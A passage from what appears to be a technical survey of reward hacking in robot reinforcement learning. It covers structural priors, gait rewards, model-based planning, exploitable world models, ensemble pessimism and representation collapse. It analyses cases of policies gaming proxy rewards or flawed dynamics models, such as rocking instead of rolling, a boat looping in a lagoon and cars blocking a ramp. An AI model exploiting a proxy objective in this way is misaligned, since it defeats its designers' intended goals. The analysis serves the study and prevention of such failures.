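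$$\dot x = -k_p(x - x^*) + f_\theta, \qquad |f_\theta| \le \epsilon$$

Far from the goal, the first term is larger than any correction, so the hand must approach. It can stop only where the two terms balance, at a distance of at most $\epsilon/k_p$. With a gain of 1 per second and a correction limit of 3 centimetres per second, the hand always ends up within 3 centimetres of the goal. The policy can't keep the hand farther away to collect reward, but it can hold it just short of the goal for as long as the reward favours doing so. The impossibility theorem for restricted policy sets still applies to the policies that remain.

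### The robot that rolled with locked hips

Locking a joint can help when changes to the reward have failed, as Sripada and Warrier's TARS robot shows. As the robot's body turns, each leg can touch the ground at four corners, so two legs crossed at 90 degrees make a wheel with eight spokes and no rim. The robot has one such wheel on each side, with a hip joint between them. The hips turn only 150 degrees in either direction, so the wheels alternate, with one carrying the robot while the other moves into position. The body completes a full turn in eight contacts.

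After each contact, the robot needs enough speed to pass over the top of the next spoke. Its kinetic energy must exceed the energy needed to raise its mass, which gives the rolling condition

$$\dot\theta^{+} > \sqrt{\frac{2g}{l}(1 - \cos\alpha)}$$

where $\dot\theta^{+}$ is the speed of rotation just after the contact, $l$ the length of a spoke and $2\alpha$ the angle between neighbouring spokes. With 12.4-centimetre spokes 45 degrees apart, the minimum is about 3.5 radians per second. To replace the speed lost at each contact, a robot of mass $m$ rolling steadily at $\dot\theta^*$ needs an angular impulse of

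$$J^* = m l^2\,\dot\theta^*\,\frac{1 - \cos 2\alpha}{\cos 2\alpha}$$

on every step, or about 41 percent of the angular momentum left after the contact. The robot supplies it by briefly extending the leg it stands on.

The numbers do not quite fit this model. Sripada and Warrier measured a speed of about 3.1 radians per second just before a contact, already below the speed needed after it, and made up the difference with torque from the hip motors. They also state a leg extension of about 5 millimetres, but their formula gives about 18. The physical robot still rolled, and the prior they later gave the learner used only the wheel's geometry, not these energy calculations.

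Training with PPO had produced only hopping or rocking in place when the reward was the only thing changed. Locking the two outer hips at 90 degrees held each pair of legs in the shape of a wheel. With the hips locked and a reward for angular velocity, the robot rolled at about 0.51 metres per second, though only in simulation. The real robot matched that speed under the hand-made controller and used somewhat less energy. Its cost of transport (energy divided by weight and distance) was 0.145, compared with 0.18 for the learned controller in simulation.

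Rocking was still possible with the lock, because a spoked wheel can rock between two spokes. The lock may have reduced the spin that rocking could produce, so that rolling scored higher. Or rolling may have scored higher all along, and with the lock PPO no longer had to bring four legs into position before any of them could roll. Sripada and Warrier don't report the returns, so it is unclear whether the original failure was a specification error or a search failure.

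The wheel shape became a handicap on rough ground. A policy that had learned to roll on flat ground kept rolling when ground height varied by up to 1 centimetre. At 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres it succeeded about a quarter of the time, and beyond that it failed. When Sripada and Warrier trained on rough ground from the start, the robot consistently learned to walk instead. Walking requires the outer legs to swing past the inner ones, so a robot with permanently locked hips could not use the gait that copes best with rough ground.

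### The leg lift that no reward could teach

Bora's humanoid kept both feet on the floor when it was supposed to lift one because of a prior, the reference motion Bora had written by hand. The motion kept every joint within its limits, but with the leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the foot it stood on. The robot weighs 69 kilograms, so gravity would tip it with a torque of about 140 newton-metres, and a foot that only rests on the ground can't counteract that torque.

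A robot can hold a pose on one foot only if its centre of mass is above that foot. The reference did not meet this condition, so no controller could have followed it slowly without falling. The reward combined a term for staying close to the reference with a large penalty for falling, and the best compromise was a pose that resembled the reference but kept both feet down. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none produced a stance on one leg when the policy ran without noise. Changing the reward weights could only select a different compromise, because the reference was still infeasible.

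The repair came from geometry. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, and tilting the ankle back by the same angle to keep the sole flat, moved the centre of mass by 0.95 centimetres per degree. A shift of 0.21 metres needed about 22 degrees. Bora used 20, which left the centre of mass 2 centimetres off, and then added the repaired motion $r(t)$ directly to the command:

$$q^* = q_0 + 0.5\,a + r(t)$$

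This is residual control with a recorded motion as the fixed part. With the policy's output $a$ at zero, the robot played back the motion and held its foot clear of the ground throughout. By contrast, a policy that had to discover the sideways tilt from the reward moved that joint only 1 to 3 of the required 20 degrees. The tilt helps little until it is nearly complete, because the robot falls if it lifts its foot before then.

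The successful lift used playback alone, so it shows that the repaired motion is possible and a good starting point, but not how well a trained correction would handle pushes or uneven ground. It is also a single case in simulation. Still, feeding the original reference forward would have tipped the robot over, and a policy limited to small corrections could not have prevented the fall. An engineer can check such a reference before training by computing the centre of mass for each pose and then playing the motion back once.

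### Gaits from rewards alone

Other robots have learned specific gaits through the reward, without a locked joint or a reference motion. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, trained the two-legged robot Cassie to walk, run, hop, gallop and skip, and showed these gaits on the real machine. Their reward depends on the position $\phi$ in a repeating cycle:

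$$R(s,\phi) = \beta + \sum_i c_i\,I_i(\phi)\,q_i(s)$$

Each $q_i$ is a measurement, $I_i(\phi)$ switches it on during part of the cycle, $c_i$ determines whether it counts for or against the robot, and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward penalises force on a foot while it should be in the air and the foot's speed while it should be on the ground. Offsetting the two feet's schedules by half a cycle gives walking or running, and using the same schedule for both gives hopping.

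A robot with the wrong gait can't easily score well on this reward. In one version, the force penalty is $1 - e^{-F^2/100}$ for a force of $F$ newtons, so a foot pressing with 20 newtons incurs 98 percent of the maximum penalty. If each foot should be in the air for half of the cycle, a robot that stands still on both feet loses about 1 unit per time step on average, before weighting, while a robot that walks well loses almost nothing.

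Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with a six-legged robot in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards that lead four-legged robots to trot made this one pronk, lifting and landing all its legs together. Hu and colleagues divided the legs into two groups of three, each with the front and rear legs of one side and the middle leg of the other, and gave a reward of 1 whenever exactly one group was on the ground. A robot could also earn this reward by hopping on three legs, so they added a second term that compares how often the two groups have recently touched the ground. The robot learned to trot, and after they accounted for friction in its joints, it walked on real flat ground and stairs.

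These results contradict any general claim that gaits need structural priors. The table sets them beside the two harder cases.

| Robot and task | What the reward measured | Structure around the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS robot, hips free | Heading and spin, in varying proportions | Joint targets | Hopped or rocked |
| TARS robot, outer hips locked | Spin, with shaping of the contacts | Joint targets, locked hips | Rolled in simulation |
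| Humanoid lifting a leg | Closeness to an impossible motion | Offsets from a standing pose | Kept both feet down |
| Cassie, several gaits | Force and speed of each foot over the cycle | Clock signal, offsets from a standing pose | Learned the gaits, on hardware |
| Six-legged robot, trot | Which feet touched the ground | Offsets from a standing pose | Trotted, on hardware |

The successful rewards measured what distinguishes the intended gait from the unwanted one. A trot and a pronk can have the same speed and similar energy use, but they differ in which feet are on the ground. The TARS robot's reward for spin did not distinguish rolling from rocking, because both involve spin. A reward for touching the ground with the eight spokes in order would have distinguished them. Since Sripada and Warrier also shaped the contact sequence, a reward like Siekmann's may partly explain why the robot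 rolled.

The distance between the starting behaviour and the desired one also matters. Cassie and the six-legged robot start near a standing pose, and a slightly better step earns slightly more reward. The TARS robot first has to fold itself into a wheel, and the humanoid has to tilt by about 20 degrees before lifting its foot helps. Rewarding the right behaviour is not enough if all the intermediate behaviours make the robot fall.

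The gait rewards also relied on some built-in structure. Siekmann and colleagues gave the policy a clock signal for each foot, defined its outputs as offsets from a standing pose and added a training term that encouraged symmetrical movement. When they trained one policy for several gaits, it often stuttered instead of hopping with its feet together. A policy trained only to hop did not have this problem, so the reward probably wasn't the cause, but they still fixed it through the reward, by adding a penalty when the feet were apart.

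None of these studies varied the reward and the structure independently on the same robot. The comparison suggests that engineers should first try rewarding a gait's defining feature if they can measure it, and build in structure when the robot can reach the gait only through a long series of unrewarded or dangerous movements.

### What structure costs

A restricted policy set can never contain a better policy for the proxy than the full set does. If $\Pi'$ is the part of $\Pi$ that the structure allows, then

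$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

A lower training score is therefore not a reason to reject a structure. The structure may have ruled out an exploit, such as the fish's flutter, or a good solution, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Designers sometimes exclude good solutions when they build in structure. Bellegarda and Ijspeert left out the usual links between their oscillators because strong links force the legs into a rhythm that may be unnatural. Without them, the policy had to learn to coordinate the legs, but it could also change the coordination as needed. Hu and colleagues decided against prescribing where each foot should land, because the robot would be unable to adjust its footing on ground that wasn't flat. *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* relied on generators that its designers chose by intuition,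 and does not establish which kind suits which task.

One way to recover lost solutions is to add a correction to the generator. *Learning to Jump from Pixels* (2021) describes this combination, in which the target for each joint is the generator's output plus a correction from the policy:

$$q^* = \mathrm{TG}(t, z) + \Delta q$$

The correction lets a robot lift its foot higher than the generator would, for instance to clear a step. It also allows some of the motions that the generator had excluded. If the robotic fish had a correction of 3 degrees that could change direction ten times a second, it could flutter again, however low the generator's frequency limit was. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit both the correction's size and how fast it can change.

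Other hacks use only permitted actions. Bora's humanoid twisted its waist with a joint target inside the allowed range, and defining actions as offsets from a standing pose did not prevent it. Locking the waist would have prevented the twist, but it would also have stopped the robot from turning its upper body.

A small set of parameters does make such hacks easier to look for. The fish's generator has six settings, so trying five values of each gives 15,625 combinations, which a fast simulator could run before training. An engineer could then compare the reward with separate measurements, such as the distance covered and the size of the stroke, and watch the runs in which they do not match. The search would miss any exploit that depends on changing the settings during a run, which a trained policy can do.

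## Giving the learner a model of the dynamics

The simulator in which an engineer would test the fish's settings is a dynamics model, but methods such as PPO learn only from the states and rewards it returns, not from its equations. Designers often know the equations of motion, or have enough data to learn them, and can build that knowledge into the controller. The controller can plan with the model at every step. Designers can also train the policy on the model's predictions, or penalise commands that seem to violate the equations.

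### Planning at every step

*Model predictive control* needs no trained policy. From the current state $s_0$, a program searches for the sequence of $H$ actions with the highest predicted return:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \quad \text{where} \quad s_{t+1}=\hat T(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\hat T$ is the model. The robot carries out the first action and measures the state it actually reached, and the program searches again from there. Prediction errors can therefore build up within one plan but not over the whole episode.

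For most machines no formula gives the best sequence of actions, so the program searches by sampling. The cross-entropy method draws several hundred random sequences from a normal distribution and predicts the return of each. It then shifts the distribution towards the best ten or twenty and draws again. After a few rounds it uses the average of the best sequences.

A planner can fail even if its model is perfect. In *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Sigaud and Thome (2024) gave a planner the exact dynamics of six simulated systems and let it look 30 steps ahead. One of them, Acrobot, is a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip above a certain height and loses 1 point per step until it does. When no 30-step sequence gets the tip that high, all sequences have the same predicted return, so the planner has no basis for choosing.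 The planner scored −500, the worst possible result, because of a failure in its search rather than its model.

### Known physics with a learned correction

El Asri and colleagues' own method, PhIHP, uses a model for both planning and training. The model adds a small neural network to equations that the designer already has:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = F_{\text{known}}(s,a) + F_{\text{learned}}(s,a)$$

The known part described each system without friction, so the network had to learn the effects of the friction that the researchers had added to the simulations. Many combinations of the two parts fit the data equally well, because the network could also relearn effects that the known part already described, such as gravity. The researchers therefore penalised the size of the learned part, so that the known physics would account for as much of the motion as possible.

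PhIHP first collects data with random actions and fits the model. It then plans with this model to collect more data, and repeats the cycle several times. Next, it uses TD3, a standard algorithm, to train a policy and an estimate of future return on trajectories that the model predicts. When the controller runs, the planner compares 20 action sequences from the policy with 200 random ones. It looks only three to six steps ahead and adds the estimated future return from the last predicted state. This estimate gives the planner information about rewards beyond its horizon, which the planner with exact dynamics lacked.

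The table shows average returns over ten runs. Only TD3 trained on the real system, which here is the simulator with friction. The last two columns give the number of real steps each method needed to reach 90 percent of its own best performance.

| Task | PhIHP | TD3 alone | Planner with exact dynamics | Steps, PhIHP | Steps, TD3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −263 | −229 | −228 | 2,000 | 86,000 |
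| Pendulum, from hanging | −356 | −368 | −597 | 5,000 | 57,000 |
| Cart and pole | 500 | 464 | 453 | 5,000 | 108,000 |
| Cart and pole, from hanging | 453 | 354 | 446 | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| Acrobot | −138 | −237 | −500 | 5,000 | 233,000 |
| Acrobot, swing up and balance | 371 | 119 | 349 | 15,000 | 500,000 |

The reduction in data is large, although the measure overrates methods that level off early at a poor score, as TD3 did on the fourth task. The known physics mattered for training, since the policy did much worse when El Asri and colleagues trained it on predictions from a purely learned model. They found that such a model predicted poorly in states it had not seen. However, the test was favourable, because friction was the only thing missing from the equations and every system was simulated.

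### Penalising violations of the equations

Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, put the physics into the policy's training loss. Their method, PIPER, starts from the equation of motion of a robot arm:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + b = \tau$$

The matrix $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of its joints and $\tau$ the motor torques. The term $b$ collects gravity, contact forces and the forces that arise from the motion itself. PIPER reads $M$ and $b$ from the simulator and trains a network $\Phi$ to predict the acceleration that follows a command $a$, which here is a set of torques. It then computes a residual:

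$$r(s,a) = M\,\Phi(s,a) + b - a$$

In each training cycle, the program runs the policy, updates $\Phi$ from the observed accelerations, and updates the policy with its usual loss plus $\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2$. The penalty works with PPO, TD3 and other common algorithms, and lengthens training by 15 to 20 percent.

Chandra and colleagues tested PIPER on four simulated arm tasks, with five random seeds each. On a reaching task, adding PIPER to the SAC algorithm cut the steps needed for 95 percent success from 24,250 to 13,250 and the final error from 7.6 to 2.2 millimetres. On a task where the arm slides an object to a distant target, success rose from 85 to 92 percent and the final error fell from 50 to 20 millimetres. For that task they also list 850,000 and 680,000 steps to reach 95 percent success, although neither reported success rate is that high. These step counts can't be right unless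 both policies later got worse.

They claim that the penalty improves control "without biasing the optimal policy", but give no proof or test. We can check the claim by substituting the equation of motion. If the simulated arm obeys it, then $a = M\ddot q + b$, and the residual becomes

$$r(s,a) = M\big(\Phi(s,a) - \ddot q\big)$$

The residual is the network's prediction error multiplied by the inertia. It doesn't measure whether a command is physically possible, because any torque the motors can produce leads to some motion that obeys the equations.

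For a single joint with an inertia of 2 and $b = 1$, a torque of 5 gives an acceleration of 2, and a torque of 9 gives 4. If the network predicts both accelerations correctly, both residuals are zero and the penalty does not affect the choice between the torques. But if the policy has rarely tried the larger torque and the network predicts an acceleration of 3, the residual is $2\times 3 + 1 - 9 = -2$. The penalty then discourages the larger torque for being unfamiliar, even though both torques obey the same physics.

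The penalty therefore leaves the best policy unchanged when the network is exact, but it also gives no guidance. When the network is inexact, the penalty can favour familiar commands over better ones, and unlike a potential-based shaping reward, it does not cancel out over an episode. Chandra and colleagues also describe the penalty as rotating policy updates towards consistent motion. Their formula for the penalty's gradient leaves out the direct effect of $a$ on the residual. When we include it, the two effects of the command cancel for an exact network.

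The penalty could help where the simulator violates its own equations. Simulators advance in small time steps, and the resulting rounding can produce motion that real physics would not allow. A network that has learned the accelerations in that motion would leave a nonzero residual, so the penalty would discourage the policy from exploiting them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that ordinary policies jitter for this reason, but they measured success, final error, training steps and consistency, not jitter itself. If the penalty does work this way, it is meant to change which policy is best in the simulator, which again contradicts the claim.

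Some of the improvement may come simply from information about the task rather than about physics. The penalty for reaching, and the penalties for pushing and sliding that build on it, include the distance between the hand and its goal.

### Hacks that obey physics

A dynamics model predicts what happens after an action but contains no information about what the designer wants. In the formula $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_T^{\pi}(s,a)$, a correct model gives the learner the right occupancy measure $F_T^{\pi}$ but doesn't change the reward $R$. The learner then calculates the right *proxy* return for every policy, so if the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, the learner will too.

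The invented wheel-like robot described earlier earned a reward of 4.5 per step for rolling and 6 for rocking in place. A planner with a perfect model of this robot and a long enough horizon would predict both rewards correctly and choose to rock, without any training.

A correct model rules out solutions that depend on false physics. With one, a simulated walker could not hook its legs together and slide along the ground, and the robotic fish's rapid flutter would produce only as much thrust as it would in real water. The boat circling in the lagoon and the cars blocking the highway ramp broke no rule of their environments, so better dynamics would not have prevented either hack.

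*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes an extreme case with two actions. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for the first action, and another gives a reward of 1 for the second. One policy always takes the first action, and another always takes the second. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. Neither the rewards nor the policies' choices depend on the state, so each policy's return is the same under every dynamics model. A better dynamics model can therefore neither cause nor repair this conflict between the reward functions.

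Better planning may even lead an agent to a hack sooner. Suppose a boat earns 1 point per step on the race course. It can also spend 20 steps without reward to reach a lagoon, where it earns 2 points per step. Over $H$ steps without discounting, staying on the course earns $H$ points and going to the lagoon earns $2(H-20)$. A planner that looks 30 steps ahead compares 30 points with 20 and stays on the course, but one that looks 50 steps ahead compares 50 with 60 and heads for the lagoon.

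However, a short horizon is not a reliable safeguard. *MONA* (2025) proposes limiting how far ahead an agent optimises, but acknowledges that the first steps towards a long hack may bring high reward by themselves, so that a short-sighted agent starts it by accident. A long horizon can also make a bad strategy less attractive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises a recommender's reward at first and lowers it once users become disillusioned.

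The boat example is only arithmetic, and the experiments on PhIHP can't confirm it because El Asri and colleagues evaluated their planners by the same reward the planners maximised. A hack would have counted as a success. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks and finer control led to more hacking, but they did not vary the planning horizon.

### When a model ranks policies wrongly

Model exploitation has a formal definition of its own. Let $T$ be the real dynamics and $T'$ the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the pair as *exploitable* on a policy set if the set contains two policies with

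$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition for rewards, with two dynamics models in place of two reward functions. The main theorem is also similar. If the policy set contains an open set, any two dynamics models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

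Return is linear in the reward but not in the dynamics, because an error at one step changes which states come later. The proof therefore takes a different approach and considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in reality but lowers it in the model, then small steps in that direction and the opposite one produce two policies that the model ranks wrongly. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns always rise and fall together there. Return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behavior of such functions on an open set determines their behavior everywhere, so the agreement must extend to all policies. The model then ranks every pair of policies correctly.

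A finite policy set guarantees that some safe but imperfect proxy exists for rewards, but there is no such general guarantee for dynamics models. The proof for rewards depends on gradually reversing a reward vector, and transition probabilities can't be reversed this way because they can't be negative and must add up to 1.

A small counterexample confirms that the guarantee fails. A system has two states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Of the three policies in the set, one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes it only in the first state. Whatever the dynamics, the first policy has the highest possible return, the second has a return of zero, and the third falls in between. Every dynamics model therefore ranks the policies identically, but the guarantee requires a safe model that ranks them somewhat differently.

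The counterexample rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that finite policy sets are dangerous, since even a very bad model ranks these three policies correctly. An engineer with ten fixed gaits has no such guarantee, and should test the most promising gaits on the robot as well as in the model. It is an open question which conditions would guarantee a safe imperfect model for a finite set.

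### How far ahead a flawed model is safe

Tiny ranking errors seldom matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a tolerance. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each model sees a difference in return of more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest *total-variation distance* between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to any set of next states. The models can't be $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

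$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. At this tolerance the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A horizon of 100 steps requires an error of $1/99^2$, or about 0.0001. The model must therefore be about a hundred times as accurate for a horizon about ten times as long.

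Part of this demand comes from fixing the tolerance at 1, which is about 9 percent of the highest possible return over 11 steps but only 1 percent over 100. If the tolerance stays at 9 percent of the highest return, an error of about 0.001 is small enough for 100 steps.

Some pair of models reaches the bound exactly. For example, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has two buttons. One button is safe, and each press of the other has a 1 percent chance of stopping the machine for good. The planner's model has the two buttons swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so a planner that trusts the model loses 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50, so the same small error loses about half the return.

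The formula is hard to use for robots. The theory covers only finitely many states and actions. Total-variation distance also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. Suppose a robot moves to exactly 1.000 metres and the model predicts exactly 1.001 metres. The true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, as it would be if the model were wrong by a kilometre. At a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only 2 steps. If both distributions were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the distance would be about 0.04, and the formula would allow 6 steps if it carries over to continuous positions. The error $\delta$ is also the largest over all states and actions, so an engineer can't estimate it from a model's average accuracy.

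Moderate horizons also work best in planning experiments. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner with a learned model did best on four tasks when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its return on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than at its usual setting. Model error may be the cause, but longer plans are also harder to search with the same number of samples, and the test doesn't separate the two.

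### Accurate models and good policies

Making the model more accurate may not solve the problem. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that a model's accuracy often has little correlation with the return of the resulting policy. Training usually minimises the model's average prediction error, which gives no extra weight to the errors that would change a decision. For example, a small error in predicting whether a foot slips may matter more than a large error in predicting how a cable sways.

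They also cite a bound that shows where accuracy is needed. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\big|J_{\hat T}(\pi) - J_T(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{m}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\pi}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the model's average error on the states and actions in the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is about 14,000. Even if the policy doesn't change at all, a model error of 0.00005 makes the bound about as large as the highest possible return of 100. The bound is therefore too loose to certify a robot, but its second term identifies the usual source of trouble. A learner that searches for high predicted return moves away from the data, where nothing has corrected the model's errors.

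### Ensembles and pessimism

The standard defence is to make the learner pessimistic wherever the model is uncertain. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful the members tend to agree, and elsewhere they tend to diverge, so their disagreement indicates where predictions are unreliable. Two methods from 2020 established the approach. MOPO subtracts the uncertainty from the reward:

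$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead sends the simulated robot to a bad state from which it can't escape whenever it tries something too uncertain.

The penalty's strength matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to three imagined gaits with invented numbers.

| Gait | Predicted reward | Disagreement | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
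|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and unfamiliar | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 2 | −25 |
| Moderate, mostly familiar | 4 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Barely moving, familiar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner picks the fast gait, whose high reward may come from an error in the model, when the penalty is weak, and barely moves when the penalty is very strong.

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found a similar pattern with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained an ensemble of five predictors on recorded walking data, then used PPO to train policies entirely on its predictions. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the policies became too cautious. An intermediate value worked best, and Li and colleagues report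 that a policy trained this way also ran on the real robot.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the experiment in simulation with newly trained models. Without a penalty, the policy again earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states, while a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward. The paper also gives an example of what Wei and colleagues describe. One of its models stayed coherent over 160 predicted steps, long after a baseline had broken down, but policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference.

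An ensemble's disagreement is more reliable for ranking predictions by error than for estimating how large the errors are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the ensemble that Li and colleagues released and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100 steps. But only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68 percent expected if disagreement had matched their size.

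Singh gives several reasons for the shortfall. Each of the five predictors shares 89 percent of its parameters with the others, so they have little room to disagree. The released program also averages their predictions after each step and gives the average back to all five, which erases the disagreement that would otherwise accumulate. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 percent.

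Raising $\lambda$ can correct a constant underestimate, but the factor needed was 6.6 for a single step and 31 over 100 steps, so no single value corrects both. This may not matter for MOPO's penalty, which is meant to account for the error of one step at a time. Singh trained no policies and studied one robot with one gait, so the practical effect of the underestimate is unknown.

Ensembles also can't detect an error that all their members share. Five models fitted to data from the robotic fish's simulator would all repeat its mistake about how much thrust a rapid flutter produces. They would disagree little about the flutter, so it would go unpenalised.

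Pessimism about the dynamics also doesn't protect against a bad reward. If the recorded data contain plenty of rocking, the ensemble predicts rocking accurately and the penalty on it is small. A gait that does the task properly but is missing from the data receives a larger penalty. Pessimism can therefore make a familiar hack more attractive relative to the intended behaviour.

### Models that predict video

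Newer world models predict camera images so researchers can use them to train and test vision-language-action policies, which take images and a written instruction and output robot commands. The world models' errors can be hard to notice because the predicted images look plausible. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names model exploitation as the characteristic failure of policies that learn from such predictions.

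*DreamTrue* (2026) measured one source of the problem by comparing the outcomes in predicted videos with those in a simulator, using 240 action sequences from four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. The baseline world model often showed a failed grasp as a success. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in the simulator would appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time in the predicted videos. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

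These figures come from evaluating policies that had all been trained elsewhere. Training in such a model is riskier because the learner is rewarded for any grasp that the model wrongly shows succeeding, which encourages the learner to repeat it. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes this risk and cites WoVR, an earlier system whose developers found that false predictions can mislead training. WoVR starts its predicted episodes from selected recorded frames, which limits how far errors can build up, and updates the model along with the policy. The survey recommends updating the policy only where data support the model, but cautions that passing this check doesn't show that the policy has improved in reality.

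### Degenerate solutions in the model's own training

A learned model has a training objective too, and that objective can have a degenerate solution of its own. Singh found one in the ensemble for ANYmal D. Each predictor outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which should represent randomness in the robot's surroundings. The training program draws a random prediction from this distribution and compares it with the true value $y$. The expected squared error is

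$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however random the world is. Li and colleagues had read the low values of $\sigma$ as a sign that the environment contained little randomness. On artificial data with known noise, Singh found that the same loss made $\sigma$ 22 times too small. The error did not affect their policies directly, because the reward penalty uses only the disagreement between predictors.

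A more serious case arises in models that predict a compressed description of an image instead of the image itself. An encoder $f$ turns each image $o_t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t = f(o_t)$, and a second network $g$ predicts the next list from the present one and the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero, but the model is useless for control. This *representation collapse* is a specification error in the sense used for policies, because no informative encoder can score better than the constant one.

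Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevented it with an inverse-dynamics loss. A third network $h$ looks at two consecutive descriptions and has to work out which action came between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\big\rVert^2$$

With a constant encoder, $h$ receives the same input every time, so its best prediction is the average action, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. Any lower loss proves that the encoder has kept some information about the images, so the collapse can't be complete.

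Without the inverse-dynamics loss, the collapse was usually partial. In a task where an arm moves a cube, a linear readout of the encoder's output recovered the cube's position fairly well (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but the gripper's opening poorly (0.27). With the loss, both scores were about 0.99 or higher. Planning with the resulting model succeeded in 84 percent of attempts on this task, versus 59 percent for a rival method that forces the encoder's outputs into a normal distribution. The two methods did about equally well on three simpler tasks.

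The new loss also determines what the model leaves out. In a test with two dots, one controlled by the actions and one moving at random, the encoder kept the position of the first and discarded the second. Ivashkov and colleagues regard this as an advantage because background movement no longer interferes with the model, but they concede that a later task may need the discarded information. For example, a person who walks past a robot arm moves independently of the robot's commands, so this loss doesn't train the encoder to record where the person is. If the encoder leaves the person out, a planner that relies on the model can't steer the arm around them.

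## Holding the policy near known behaviour

A learned dynamics model is most reliable near the data it was fitted to, and a hand-written reward is similarly most reliable on familiar behaviour. Average speed is a sensible reward for highway traffic while cars drive normally, because faster traffic then means shorter trips. It stopped being sensible when the cars trained by Pan and colleagues parked on the ramp, which human drivers almost never do. If a proxy fails mainly on unfamiliar behaviour, an engineer can look for a policy that earns more proxy reward than a known policy but still behaves much like it.

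### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues build a definition of reward hacking on this idea. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as an imitation of human driving. Let $\mu_0$ be its occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1, so that the return $J$ becomes an average reward per step. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is a positive number $r$:

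$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]$$

Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

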